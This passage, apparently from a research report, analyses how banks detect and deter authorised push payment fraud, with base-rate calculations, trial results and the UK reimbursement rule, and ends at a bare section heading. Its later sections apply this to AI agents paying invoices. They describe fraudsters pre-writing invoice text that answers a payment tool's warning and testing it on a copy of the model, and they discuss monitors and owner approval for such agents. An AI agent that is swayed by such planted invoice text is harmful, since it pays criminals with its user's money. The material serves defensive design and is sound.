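UK Finance does not explain the gap, but one likely reason is that a stopped APP payment is hard to classify. When a bank blocks a thief's payment, the account holder can confirm that they never made it, whereas the victim of an APP scam believes the payment is genuine and tells the bank so. If the customer abandons the payment after a warning, the bank may never learn whether it stopped a scam or a legitimate purchase.

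Without a prevention figure, nobody can tell from the losses whether detection is improving, because

losses = attempts × (1 − detection rate)

where all three are measured by value. Suppose that banks stopped half of attempted APP fraud in 2024. Losses that year were £484.0 million, so criminals would have attempted £968 million. If they attempted the same amount in 2025, the detection rate fell to about 40%. However, BioCatch, a fraud detection company, reports in a foreword to UK Finance's figures that scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose by 62% in 2025. If the value of attempts rose as fast, the detection rate went up to about 63%.

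Malicious redirection, which includes invoice scams, fell from over half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to malicious payee scams, in which the named payee is the criminal, rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance points out that name checks and warnings can catch a diverted payment, but somebody who believes in an investment will probably pay anyway. A bank also has far less to check a payment against in a malicious payee scam. Criminals may also have moved to these scams for other reasons, such as the ease of advertising on social media.

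### Published detection rates

A few detection rates for victim-authorised fraud are public. One large British bank told Frontier Economics that in 2025 it detected 53% of scam payments by value before they completed. The bank had raised this rate by 43% since 2021, which implies a 2021 rate of about 37% if the increase is relative. Over that time it had bought new detection technology and spent £3.6 million on additional and more senior staff to speak to customers. The bank is anonymous and volunteered the figure, so its detection rate may well be above average.

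Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, found much lower rates. ASIC's *Scam prevention, detection and response by the four major banks* (2023) reports that the country's biggest banks detected and stopped about 13% of their customers' scam payments. For smaller banks, ASIC's *Anti-scam practices of banks outside the four major banks* (2024) reports 19% of A$232 million in scam payments in the 2022–23 financial year, though data were missing for some of the reviewed banks. The rate varied significantly between banks, according to an ASIC press release (2024).

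These figures can't be used to rank the two countries' banks. The 13% leaves out scams that a bank prevented before the customer made the payment, so it may miss some of the banks' most successful interventions. The British figure is also more recent, and banks in both countries have been under pressure to improve.

None of these sources gives a false-alarm rate. Frontier Economics reports that firms supplied no comparable data on false alarms, on how often they held payments, or on how many legitimate payments they delayed. Without these figures, the detection rates are hard to judge. One firm reported that its weekly alerts rose by 207% during 2025 and that the value of fraud it prevented rose by 193%. The value of fraud prevented per alert therefore fell only slightly, which suggests that the number of investigators, not the number of suspicious payments, had limited how much fraud the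 firm prevented.

### The base-rate problem

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when scams are rare. Frontier Economics estimates that customers made an average of 34,700 scam payments a month through Faster Payments between October 2024 and September 2025, counting only scams that victims reported within three months. Pay.UK, which operates the system, counted 521.3 million Faster Payments in March 2026 (*Payment Statistics March 2026*, 2026). Rounding the scam payments to 35,000 a month gives about one scam in every 14,900 payments.

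Let π be the share of payments that are scams, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of scam payments, far better than any of the published rates, and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would catch 31,500 of the 35,000 scam payments, but it would also flag about 5.21 million of the other 521.27 million payments. Only about one in 166 of its alarms would be real.

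Investigators might accept five false alarms for every real one. That allows 157,500 false alarms a month across 521.27 million payments, a rate of at most about 0.03%. The monitor could then wrongly flag about three honest payments in every 10,000, instead of a hundred.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,213,000 | 0.6% | 165 |
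| 0.1% | 521,000 | 5.7% | 17 |
| 0.03% | 157,500 | 16.7% | 5 |
| 0.01% | 52,000 | 38% | 1.7 |

The choice of data makes little difference. The number of scams comes from an earlier period than the number of payments, and March 2026 was a busy month. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real rises to 0.66% using the average month in the year to March 2026 (472 million payments), and to 0.8% using Frontier Economics' ratio of 90 scam payments per million.

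An alarm from the first monitor has a likelihood ratio of 90% / 1% = 90, so it raises the odds of fraud from 1 in 14,900 to about 1 in 165. Raising them to 1 in 5 requires a ratio of nearly 3,000. A single clue as strong as the earlier misspelt email address, which had a ratio of 200, is far too weak to pick out a scam from among all payments, so banks have to combine many clues.

They can also concentrate on riskier payments. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of payments go to a new payee and that these include 80% of scam payments. If the monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks only payments to new payees, it produces about ten false alarms for each real one instead of 165. But it misses the other 20% of scam payments, so its overall detection rate drops to 72%.

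This kind of trade-off affects purchase scams most. They made up 71% of APP cases in 2025, with an average loss of £671, and most involve a single payment that looks like ordinary shopping. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention of small, one-off scam payments was "almost non-existent", because alerts on them could overwhelm its staff. The large bank's 53% detection rate is a share of value, so the share of payments detected could be much lower.

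### Scams that take months to surface

All of this assumes that a bank eventually learns which payments were scams, and for some scams it learns very late. UK Finance (2026) noted in a July statement that victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they are being scammed. Its annual figures show how much scam types differ.

| Type of scam, 2025 | Cases | Payments per case | Average loss per case |
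|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | 1.5 | £671 |
| Invoice and mandate | 2,305 | 1.6 | £17,900 |
| Advance fee | 24,080 | 3.5 | £2,400 |
| Investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | £14,900 |
| Romance | 6,335 | 9.7 | £6,200 |

The average payment in a romance scam was about £640, which could also be the amount of an ordinary invoice. Investment scams involve fewer payments but can stay hidden for longer. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims take as long as 18 months on average to report one. That evidence comes from 594 cases from Refundee, a company that helps victims claim their money back and may therefore see an unusually large share of slow and difficult cases.

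Late discovery of fraud puts wrong labels in the data that banks use to train their models. A supervised model learns from past payments labelled as scam or genuine, and a payment that nobody has reported is normally labelled genuine. Suppose a woman sends money to a romance fraudster every month from January to October and reports it in November. If her bank trains a model in July, the training data will label her first six payments as genuine. Including them is worse than leaving them out, because training on them pushes the model to treat similar payments as safe.

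Her own payment history becomes misleading too. In January the fraudster is a new payee and £640 is an unusual amount. By July the bank has a record of regular payments to the same person, and another £640 looks normal. UK Finance describes a similar pattern in investment scams, which often start with small payments that attract no attention, so later, larger ones are harder to detect.

Measured detection rates suffer as well. Let *d* be the true detection rate and ρ the share of missed scams that victims have reported by the time the bank does its sums. If the bank confirms the scams it stops immediately, then

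measured detection rate = *d* / (*d* + ρ(1 − *d*))

Suppose the true detection rate is 40%. In Frontier Economics' data for 2023, victims had reported 84% of scam payments within three months. If victims have reported that share of the payments the bank missed, the measured rate is 44%, close to the true rate. But if victims of investment scams have reported only 20% of the missed payments, the measured rate is 77%. A bank could therefore appear best at detecting the scams that victims take longest to report.

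A bank can also record a correct alert as a false alarm. Staff told Frontier Economics of hours-long calls after which some customers still refused to believe they were being scammed. If the bank then releases the payment and labels the alert false, the monitor looks worse than it is. Training the monitor on that record would also make it less likely to raise the next alarm.

Some fraud is never labelled as fraud in bank records. In a survey for the UK's payments regulator in January 2025, 49% of APP fraud victims had not tried to get their money back, though some of them may have told their bank anyway. Other cases are hard to classify. For every 100 cases that banks confirm as APP scams, they reject another seven as civil disputes, where, for example, a builder may have done poor work rather than committed fraud.

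A bank can wait for late reports to correct its fraud labels before it trains or evaluates a model. Waiting 18 months would capture many of the investment scams, but the bank would then be training the model on fraud that is 18 months old. When Frontier Economics compared losses over time, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months of the payment. This treats each period alike but excludes scams reported later. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, so its total for 2025 includes scams from earlier years. The two approaches have led to a dispute about whether losses are rising.

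### What the sending bank can see

The sending bank starts with the customer's history. It can check whether the amount is unusual, whether the payee is new, and whether the payment would empty the account. It may also buy information about how risky the destination account is. Its app can record which device the customer is using and habits that help to identify them, such as how they type and handle the device. Some banks also receive live signals from mobile networks. One bank said it combines the results of 33 AI models to choose which payments its staff should discuss with customers.

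Much of this works better against theft than against scams, because in a scam the real customer is using their own phone. Interviewees told Frontier Economics that bank transfers carry less data than card payments, and that a criminal can suppress the remaining behavioural signs by coaching the victim. One fraud-technology supplier said that sometimes the customer does not appear to be a victim.

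Fraud is even harder to spot in business accounts because, as UK Finance notes, businesses regularly make large genuine payments. A £640 payment to a timber merchant would barely stand out. Businesses bore £28.0 million of the £41.3 million lost to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, an average of about £23,000 per business case.

### What the receiving bank adds

A mule account can look suspicious even when every payment into it looks ordinary. If customers of ten different banks each send £640 to the same account, each sending bank sees one modest payment to a new payee, but the receiving bank sees an account that opened last month, takes in £6,400 from ten strangers and sends it on within the hour.

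If each payment is three times as likely under fraud as under honest use, one payment raises the odds of fraud from 1 in 14,900 to only about 1 in 5,000. If the ten payments were independent evidence about the account, their ratios would multiply to 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000. They are not fully independent, because a new online shop also takes money from strangers, so the combined ratio is smaller. Quick onward transfers would help to distinguish the mule from the shop, which might keep some of its takings to pay for stock.

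Scam payments are also more concentrated among receiving firms than among sending firms. From April to December 2023, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the firms with the lowest. For outgoing fraud, the ratio was 12 to 14. Firms have since told Frontier Economics that they have new systems for monitoring incoming payments, run tighter checks when someone opens an account, and search for "second-generation" mules, which receive money from other mules rather than from victims. UK Finance's intelligence unit counted 12,438 mules that its members disrupted in 2025.

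The receiving bank can also freeze a suspicious payment after it arrives, but this often comes too late. In the year after October 2024, sending banks reported that receiving banks returned some or all of the money in 28% of claims, which amounted to only 16% of the money overall. If one bank closes a mule account, the criminal can still open another elsewhere. A small payment firm that kept blocking linked accounts told Frontier Economics that the process was "endless".

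### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha* measured how much a payment system operator's view of the whole network might help banks find criminal accounts. The Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran the experiment jointly. No suitable real data existed, so the researchers generated a year of artificial data that resembled British retail payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks. They added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, including some in which money converges on one account from many, fans out, or travels in a circle.

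Each simulated bank had complete data on its own customers, including their cash and card use. The payment system had data on every transfer between banks, but only its time, amount and purpose and coded identifiers for the two accounts. The researchers trained models on seven types of scheme in the first nine months, then tested them on the last three months. They left the other three types out of training to test how well the models handled new patterns.

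| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known patterns | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| Overall | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Banks that used the payment system's risk scores found 12% more illicit accounts than banks alone, and 26% more when the pattern was new. These are gains of about five and eight percentage points, and the BIS Innovation Hub describes the overall improvement as "material, but small". Banks did best when they fed the scores into their own models and learned from past investigations when to rely on them. Relying on the scores alone would have made detection worse. The scores helped most with schemes that spread across many accounts and banks, and least with those that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash.

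Training on labelled cases improved detection more than the network view did. Among the models that used only payment system data, those trained on labelled cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while those that looked for unusual accounts found 6%. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts flagged as unusual were legitimate. Most unusual behaviour is not criminal, so a monitor that flags anything unusual will mostly flag honest people.

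The labelled models also raised many false alarms. In the main comparison, every model flagged 1% of accounts, and about 1% of accounts were illicit, so a model that found 44% of the illicit accounts was wrong about roughly 56% of the accounts it flagged. The project also cites reports that up to 95% of alerts from real bank systems are false. It calls this a false positive rate, but the figure is a share of alerts, while the false-alarm rate in the calculation above is a share of honest payments.

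Hertha's success rates are probably higher than banks could achieve against APP fraud. Illicit transactions made up 0.04% of its data, about six times the share of scams among Faster Payments. The researchers created the illicit accounts, so no label was late, missing or disputed. They also designed the "new" patterns, with advice from experts, and real criminals may invent stranger ones. The data included no business accounts. The models were used to detect money laundering, which can follow a scam, rather than the victim's own payment. The results are therefore better evidence that banks can find mule accounts than that they can recognise when a customer is being deceived.

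### A monitor that sees one agent

A monitor attached to a single firm's agent is in much the same position as a sending bank. It may have plenty of data on the firm's habits, but it sees only one of the payments going into the mule account. Unlike the bank, it can also read the fraudster's email, so it could exceed the 53% detection rate. Bank records can't show how much the email would improve detection, because the banks never had it.

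Late discovery would be a particular problem for such a monitor. If the agent pays the £640 to the fraudster, nobody may notice until the real timber merchant chases the unpaid invoice, perhaps a month or two later. Until then, the agent's log shows a successful task. The agent may also have saved the new account number in the firm's ledger. Checking the ledger could have raised doubts about the first fraudulent invoice, but when a second arrives, its account number will match the one saved there. A firm can avoid this by preventing the agent from changing a supplier's saved details until somebody has verified the new ones.

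A monitor that sees only one session has even less information. If the agent pays a fake supplier once a month for ten months, each session contains one routine payment. A monitor with the full history could see that all ten payments went to an account that entered the records through a single email, but it would have to check that email rather than take the nine earlier payments as evidence that the account is legitimate.

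Firms that test these monitors should also be careful with small samples. If scams were as rare among an agent's payments as they are among Faster Payments, a test on 10,000 ordinary payments would probably contain no scams. The test could still give a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate, but confirming a low rate takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest payments, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% with 95% confidence, ten times the 0.03% in the calculation above. Ruling out rates above 0.03% at the same confidence takes about 10,000 honest payments with no false alarms.

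A company that runs agents for many firms could compare payments across them, as the payment system did in Hertha. That system used only coded account identifiers and basic transaction data, so firms may be able to pool some of this information without sharing their invoices or emails. The firms would also have to report which alerts turned out to be fraud, because Hertha's models performed poorly without labelled cases.

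## Trials of warnings, delays and payee checks

When a bank suspects a scam, the customer often still wants to make the payment. The bank can warn the customer, delay the payment, or look for information that the fraudster did not supply. Most of the randomised trials test warnings, but these are the least promising of the three measures for AI agents, because a fraudster can anticipate the warning and answer it in the invoice.

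### Warnings and buttons in a simulated bank app

In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (2023), Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca tested warnings in a simulated bank app. They recruited 15,888 UK adults online, and 8,958 of them completed all three payment tasks: a kitchen-fitting invoice, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. Each participant saw one fraudulent request, which contained telltale signs, and two legitimate ones. Participants had a financial incentive to tell them apart. In two similar experiments described in Open Banking's *Preliminary analysis* (2021), people earned more for making legitimate payments and less for making fraudulent ones.

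The trial compared eight versions of the app. The standard version had the kind of warnings banks already used. Other versions added one or both of two features: messages about the money at stake, and prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Four versions were targeted, meaning they showed warnings mainly when the app rated a payment as risky.

With the standard version, 22% of participants made the fraudulent payment. The added messages reduced this to about 18% but had no effect on the tax scam. The buttons reduced it to 10%, and a targeted version with buttons reduced it to 4%. For the kitchen invoice, which most resembles the timber merchant's, the targeted version with buttons cut the share who paid the fraudster from 16% to 3%.

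The buttons combine several kinds of friction. The cancel button prompts the payer to reconsider, saving the payment for later delays it, and calling the bank could bring in outside information. Akesson and colleagues added all the buttons at once, so the trial can't show which of them caused the effect.

### More suspicion or better judgement

A warning can reduce fraud by helping people recognise scams, or just by making them refuse more payments, genuine or not. Balanced accuracy helps to separate the two effects because it gives equal weight to the share of scams people pay and the share of genuine payments they refuse. Here a refusal to pay counts as an alarm.

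| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Made the honest payments | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 57% | 67.5% |
| Standard with buttons | 10% | about 43% | 66.5% |
| Standard with messages and buttons | 8% | about 37% | 64.5% |
| Targeted | about 22% | 65% | 71.5% |
| Targeted with buttons | 4% | 50% | 73% |

Some of these entries were calculated by adding a rounded average effect to the standard version's figures, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. In the standard app, the buttons cut fraudulent payments by 12 percentage points and honest ones by about 14, so people became more suspicious without getting better at telling the requests apart. Akesson and colleagues emphasize the relative changes, which are more favorable to the buttons, since fraudulent payments fell by more than half and honest ones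 by about a quarter.

Targeting alone had no significant effect on fraud, but it increased honest payments by 8 points, probably because the app had stopped warning people about them. Most of the improvement in judgement therefore came from removing unnecessary warnings. The buttons helped people act on their doubts.

An experiment in Kenya supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed people 12 text messages, some of them scams, and after the sixth message gave a randomly chosen half of the participants tips on spotting scams, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can You Spot a Scam?*. Only 2% of participants classified every message correctly. *Financial fraud in developing countries* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) found that the tips did not help people tell scams from genuine messages. The OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds*, which reviews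 this research, explains that the tips made people more likely to call any message a scam.

When scams are rare, making customers suspicious of all payments stops many honest payments for each scam prevented. In the British trial, one request in three was fraudulent, compared with about one in 14,900 Faster Payments. If the targeted version with buttons had the same effects across all payments, customers would abandon about 5,800 honest payments for each scam it prevented. If a bank used it only when a monitor raised an alarm, and the monitor raised five false alarms for each real one, customers would abandon about two honest payments for each scam prevented. Both figures are probably too high, because Akesson and colleagues had told participants that some requests might not be legitimate. Even in the standard app, participants refused 43% of honest payments, which no bank's customers would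 do.

An Irish trial could provide better evidence on judgement. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) is a registered plan to test 3,000 people in a simulated banking app, with 750 in each of four groups. One group would see a standard app, another generic fraud tips, another tips specific to the scam in each scenario, and the last a visual warning with little text. The tips would appear just before the customer confirmed the payment. The researchers, from the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin, planned to count honest and fraudulent payments separately, along with how many participants got every decision right. They would also measure confidence, since tips could make people more confident without making them more accurate. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, contains no results.

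### What a simulated purchase leaves out

Every fraudulent request in the British trial contained clues that a careful reader could find, and the researchers left out scams that rely entirely on phone calls or meetings. Participants spent about seven minutes on each scenario and risked part of a survey payment, whereas a romance fraudster may have months to win a victim's trust, and the victim may be risking their savings.

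Nobody coached the participants either. A real fraudster can tell a victim in advance that the bank will ask about the payment, supply the answers, and stay on the phone while the victim taps through the screens. The simulated fraudsters also couldn't adapt to the app, whereas a real one who knew about the "save for later" button could say that the offer ends tonight. IMLPO's *Why behavioural science may be the missing piece*, an article for anti-money-laundering staff, says that a generic pop-up may have to overcome hours or days of grooming.

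Akesson and colleagues had good reasons to use a simulation. They estimate that a trial in a live payment app might need many millions of payments because fraud is rare, and it would also depend on the bank finding out which payments were fraudulent. Their design works well for comparing screens, but the fall from 22% to 4% probably overstates how much the same buttons would help a coached victim, because the buttons suit a customer who already has doubts and needs an easy way out.

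### Warnings to real customers

Trials in which somebody tries to deceive people give more direct evidence, although most are small and test warnings given well before the fraud. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes a trial in which volunteers phoned 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. The volunteers warned some of them about fraud and asked others about television. Two or four weeks later, callers tried a mock fraud on them, and those who had been warned were less susceptible. A warning about the specific scam lost some of its effect over time. The mock fraud was a single phone call, which is much weaker persuasion than weeks of grooming.

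Jensen and colleagues' own study used records from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. In September 2020 the bank sent customers over 40 a message through its online banking portal about criminals who call and pretend to be from the bank, the tax authorities or the police. The researchers compared 247 known fraud victims with 1,200 other customers, before and after the message and on either side of the age limit. They found no significant effect in any of their models.

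That result is only weak evidence about warnings at the moment of payment. Customers could have read the message months before a fraudster called. In 149 of the 247 cases, criminals misused login details obtained by phone, so most of the fraud was not APP fraud. With so few victims, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. One of the bank's anti-fraud experts raised the more general problem that it is odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

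National Australia Bank (NAB) shows its warnings during the payment. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after an alert in November and December 2024. An earlier press release, Finextra's *NAB’s scam alerts prompt customers to stop $270 million in payments*, reports that customers abandoned 12% of payments after a prompt in the app. Neither announcement gives the share of the abandoned payments that were scams or compares them with similar payments that received no alert. Some customers may have abandoned legitimate purchases, and others may have paid the same fraudster another way.

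### Warning fatigue and targeting

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) recommends considering targeted warnings. According to the University of Nottingham's *Why we fall for scams* (2025), John Gathergood, who co-authored the British trial, wrote this review. It relies partly on the trial, so it isn't independent confirmation.

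The review explains how fraudsters exploit scarcity, trust, convincing detail and pressure to act quickly. A useful intervention would prompt customers to reconsider whether the story is plausible and give them time to think. But most customers know that their payments are usually routine, so if the app warns them every time, they may learn to dismiss the warning by what Gathergood calls muscle memory. Researchers have demonstrated this in other settings, and he suggests only that it could also happen with payments. He also notes that some people have already committed to a purchase when they reach the payment screen and want to get it over with. A warning might therefore work better on the marketplace or messaging service where the scam begins.

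The trial offers some direct evidence of fatigue. The messages about losing money had no significant effect when the fraudulent request came third, after two honest ones. The buttons still worked in that position, where the targeted version with buttons reduced fraud from 18% to 1%. However, participants made all three decisions in roughly 20 minutes, which may be a poor guide to years of using a bank app. The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks’ scam warnings fail* reports that only 33% of UK adults surveyed said they read fraud warnings before paying. The survey was done for Tunic Pay, a fraud-prevention firm with a commercial interest in the result.

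Fraud victims seem willing to accept slower payments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covered 506 people who said they had fallen for APP fraud since November 2024. Of these victims, 81% would accept slight payment delays in return for protection, as would 83% of adults in general. Only 36% of victims put speed among their three main considerations when choosing how to pay, compared with 78% for security. The survey doesn't report whether victims had seen a warning or why they went ahead, so it can't show which warnings failed.

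People may accept a delay without expecting it to work. In the Tunic Pay survey, 75% considered delays of up to 72 hours ineffective against fraud, and 73% thought the same of having to call the bank. Most victims in the regulator's data lost less than £200, and a bank that held every payment of that size would inconvenience many honest customers. According to Frontier Economics, stronger controls already appear to have increased friction in some cases after the UK changed its rules on repaying victims.

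### Holds, phone calls and refusals

A hold keeps money in the account while somebody investigates. In the UK, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 allow a bank to hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to contact the customer or a third party. In Ontario, investment firms may place a temporary hold if they reasonably believe that somebody is financially exploiting the account holder. Guidance from Hong Kong's monetary authority suggests that banks consider halting a payment, or involving the police, when a customer wants to go ahead despite an alert. The OECD lists these powers and found 59 authorities with some requirement for firms to stop fraud they detect, but it does not measure how much fraud the holds prevent.

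A delay gives the customer time to calm down or talk to a relative. Another victim may also report the same account, giving the bank evidence it lacked an hour earlier. But the fraudster can use the time too, by calling again to explain the delay. A victim who talks only to the fraudster during a two-day hold may be more convinced at the end than at the start.

Many banks therefore combine a hold with a call from trained staff, who can ask questions that a pop-up can't and may recognise the fraudster's script from other cases. The OECD cites interviews in which fraud-prevention practitioners praised such interventions, but this is expert opinion, and practitioners probably remember the successes better than the honest customers they delayed. ASIC, the Australian regulator, found that frontline staff sometimes missed warning signs or failed to pass cases on, and that only two of the six banks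 it reviewed in depth had procedures covering the key areas. The British bank with the 53% detection rate had invested in both staff and technology, so its result doesn't show how much the calls contributed.

Some victims still insist on paying after a long call. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict the transactions of anyone the police reasonably believe will send money to a scammer. An order initially lasts up to 30 days. The police don't have to persuade the victim, so the fraudster's influence over the victim matters much less.

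A mistaken restriction is worse than a mistaken warning, because an honest customer can dismiss a warning in seconds but a restriction could stop them from using their own money for weeks. An alarm from a monitor with five false alarms for each real one would not justify a restriction. Suppose the police then contact the payee on an independently obtained number, and the payee denies asking for the money. With the earlier invented figures, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 99, so it raises the odds of fraud from 1 to 5 to nearly 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A power to override the victim is easiest to defend when the police use it together with an independent check.

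Finding someone to call may be harder in a romance or investment scam, because the supposed payee is the criminal. The police would have to look for other evidence, such as reports from earlier victims or a stolen photograph on the fraudster's profile.

### Checking the payee's name

Confirmation of Payee, the British system, checks the payee's name against the receiving bank's records when a customer pays somebody for the first time. Pay.UK's article *Learnings from Europe’s fight against payment fraud* reports that it covers more than 99% of Faster Payments. The European version returns a match, a close match or no match. KPMG's *Verification of Payee* (2025) gives Bernhard Müller and Bernard Müller as an example of a close match. A company can still authorise the payment when the names don't match.

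Evidence that name checks reduce fraud comes mostly from comparisons over time. According to the trade publication Vixio, the UK regulator concluded early on that the service had reduced accidental misdirection and prevented an even larger rise in APP fraud. The regulator also thought name checks alone would not be enough. Malicious redirection has made up a falling share of British losses, which is consistent with a benefit but doesn't prove one. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million name checks between October 2025 and February 2026, but this figure doesn't show how many frauds the checks stopped.

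RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* reports a much stronger claim by Tietoevry Banking, a financial technology firm, that name checks cut "all-cause fraud" in the Netherlands by 81%. Name checks have no obvious way to stop fraud with stolen cards, or sales by a fake trader whose account is in the matching name. A fall that large in all fraud would need other causes, so the figure is a poor estimate of the checks' effect.

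Payee checks can report a mismatch even when the payee is correct. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* attributes these false mismatches to shortened names, aliases and companies that collect payments for others. If mismatches are frequent, customers may start to ignore them. The check then works much like a warning, because the customer decides whether to believe the receiving bank's information or the fraudster's explanation for the mismatch.

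Many businesses skip the check when they send payments in bulk. According to Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee*, the bank's customers opted out of the check for 80% of standard euro transfers in payment files in January 2026, and for 67% of instant ones. A firm that lets an agent handle its accounts payable could easily opt out too. The agent might then make hundreds of payments without the one check that uses the receiving bank's records.

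### Warning or delaying an agent

A payment tool can show an agent the same warning it shows a person. Suppose the warning is that the timber merchant's account is new and the name does not match. The agent's language model receives this along with the invoice, in which a fraudster may already have written that the merchant now uses a billing company and that banks often report a mismatch. Unlike a fraudster on the phone, who can improvise, this one has to prepare the reply in advance, but may be able to test it on a copy of the model.

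Unlike Akesson and colleagues, a firm testing an agent can run thousands of test invoices through a copy of it, with and without a warning, and know which ones are fraudulent. The invoices should include some with honest changes of bank details, because a warning might make the agent refuse every change without making it better at recognizing fraud. The results will apply to the attacks in the test, but a fraudster may write a more effective one.

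The buttons may not work for agents either. An agent's equivalent would be an explicit option to cancel the payment, postpone it or refer it to the owner. The models in Xu's tests rarely chose "cannot verify" even when it was the only right answer. A newer agent might do better with payments, but a firm should test whether the agent uses the option before relying on it.

Delaying payment is more practical for invoices than for purchases such as a laptop, where the buyer wants to pay now. Suppliers often allow 30 days for payment, so a two-day hold may cause no problems. But the hold has to trigger a check, such as asking the bank for any reports about the account or calling the merchant, because the agent learns nothing from rereading the invoice.

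Refusing an agent's payment is easier to justify than refusing a person's. Singapore's law restricts how adults spend their own money, and many people will object to that on principle. An agent has no comparable claim to spend its user's money, so the user can set a rule that the agent can't override. For example, the payment software could refuse every transfer to an unfamiliar account until somebody records an independent check. This would delay legitimate payments and require someone to check them.

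The firm should enforce this rule outside the language model and supply the merchant's phone number from its own records. An agent that does the check itself may take the number from a website the fraudster built.

### When the owner approves

Many firms will want a person to approve an agent's payments. The agent's owner then faces much the same problem as a bank customer looking at a warning. None of the trials above tested people who supervise agents, so they can't show how often owners would approve a fraudulent payment, but they suggest that approval could become routine.

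Suppose the agent pays 50 invoices a month and asks its owner to approve each one. If scams were as rare as they are among Faster Payments, the owner would see one about every 25 years. A real firm's rate could be much higher, but the owner would still approve many honest payments before seeing a fraudulent one. The owner therefore has little reason to study each request, especially since they bought the agent to avoid reading invoices.

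Targeting the requests helps, though less than one might hope. Suppose two of the 50 payments each month go to an unfamiliar account, and the agent asks only about those. The owner now sees 24 requests a year instead of 600. Even if every scam involves an unfamiliar account, only about one request in 600 is fraudulent. The owner could approve every request for years without making a visible mistake, and each uneventful approval would make the next one easier.

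The approval request should therefore require a fact that the owner has to obtain. If the screen only displays "Pay £640 to the timber merchant?", the owner is likely to approve, because they do want to pay the merchant. A better screen would show the old and new account numbers, identify the email as the source of the new one, and require the owner to record what the merchant said on the phone. That call would still be necessary if another language model handled the approval.

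At five minutes each, calls about all 600 payments would take 50 hours a year, and calls about only the 24 payments to unfamiliar accounts would take two hours. The call can also protect an owner who believes the fraudster's email, if the software won't release the money on the owner's approval alone.

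## Before and after the UK made banks repay victims

On 7 October 2024, the UK began requiring payment firms to repay most victims of APP fraud. The rule also made receiving banks, which held the mule accounts, pay half of each refund. APP losses then fell by about a fifth by one measure and rose by about a fifth by another.

### Who pays under the rule

Many large banks had already been repaying victims under a voluntary code that began in May 2019. In 2023, its members repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, according to Frontier Economics, while firms outside the code repaid 17%. The sending bank normally paid the whole refund, even if the receiving bank had let a criminal open the mule account.

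The 2024 rule covers Faster Payments, and the Bank of England has a similar one for CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. The Faster Payments rule protects individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The small business that buys from the timber merchant would probably qualify if a fraudster tricked its bookkeeper into paying the £640. Whether it would qualify if its AI agent made the payment is a separate legal question.

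When the business reports the scam, the sending bank has two hours to notify the receiving bank and normally five business days to pay the refund. It can pause the five-day deadline to gather information, but it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. If it deducts the full £100, the business gets back £540 and each bank covers £270.

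Customers have to meet a standard of caution, which requires them to consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report the scam promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and agree to a police report if the bank asks for one. The bank can refuse a refund only if the customer failed to do one of these things through gross negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness. It can't apply the standard or the excess to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

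The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between two accounts at the same bank, payments for unlawful purposes, and civil disputes. It also excludes payments to another account in the customer's name if the customer controlled that account.

The financial effect on a bank therefore depended on its role in the payment and on whether it had followed the voluntary code.

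| | Before October 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank in the code | Usually refunded its own customers | Pays half of each qualifying refund |
| Sending bank outside the code | Usually refunded little | Pays half of each qualifying refund |
| Receiving bank | Usually paid nothing | Pays half of each qualifying refund |

A code member that had refunded its customers in full could now recover half the cost from the receiving bank, so it had slightly less financial reason to stop its own customers from paying fraudsters. If liability changes behaviour, the largest changes should be in how firms monitor incoming payments and how firms outside the code monitor outgoing ones.

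### How Frontier Economics measured the fall

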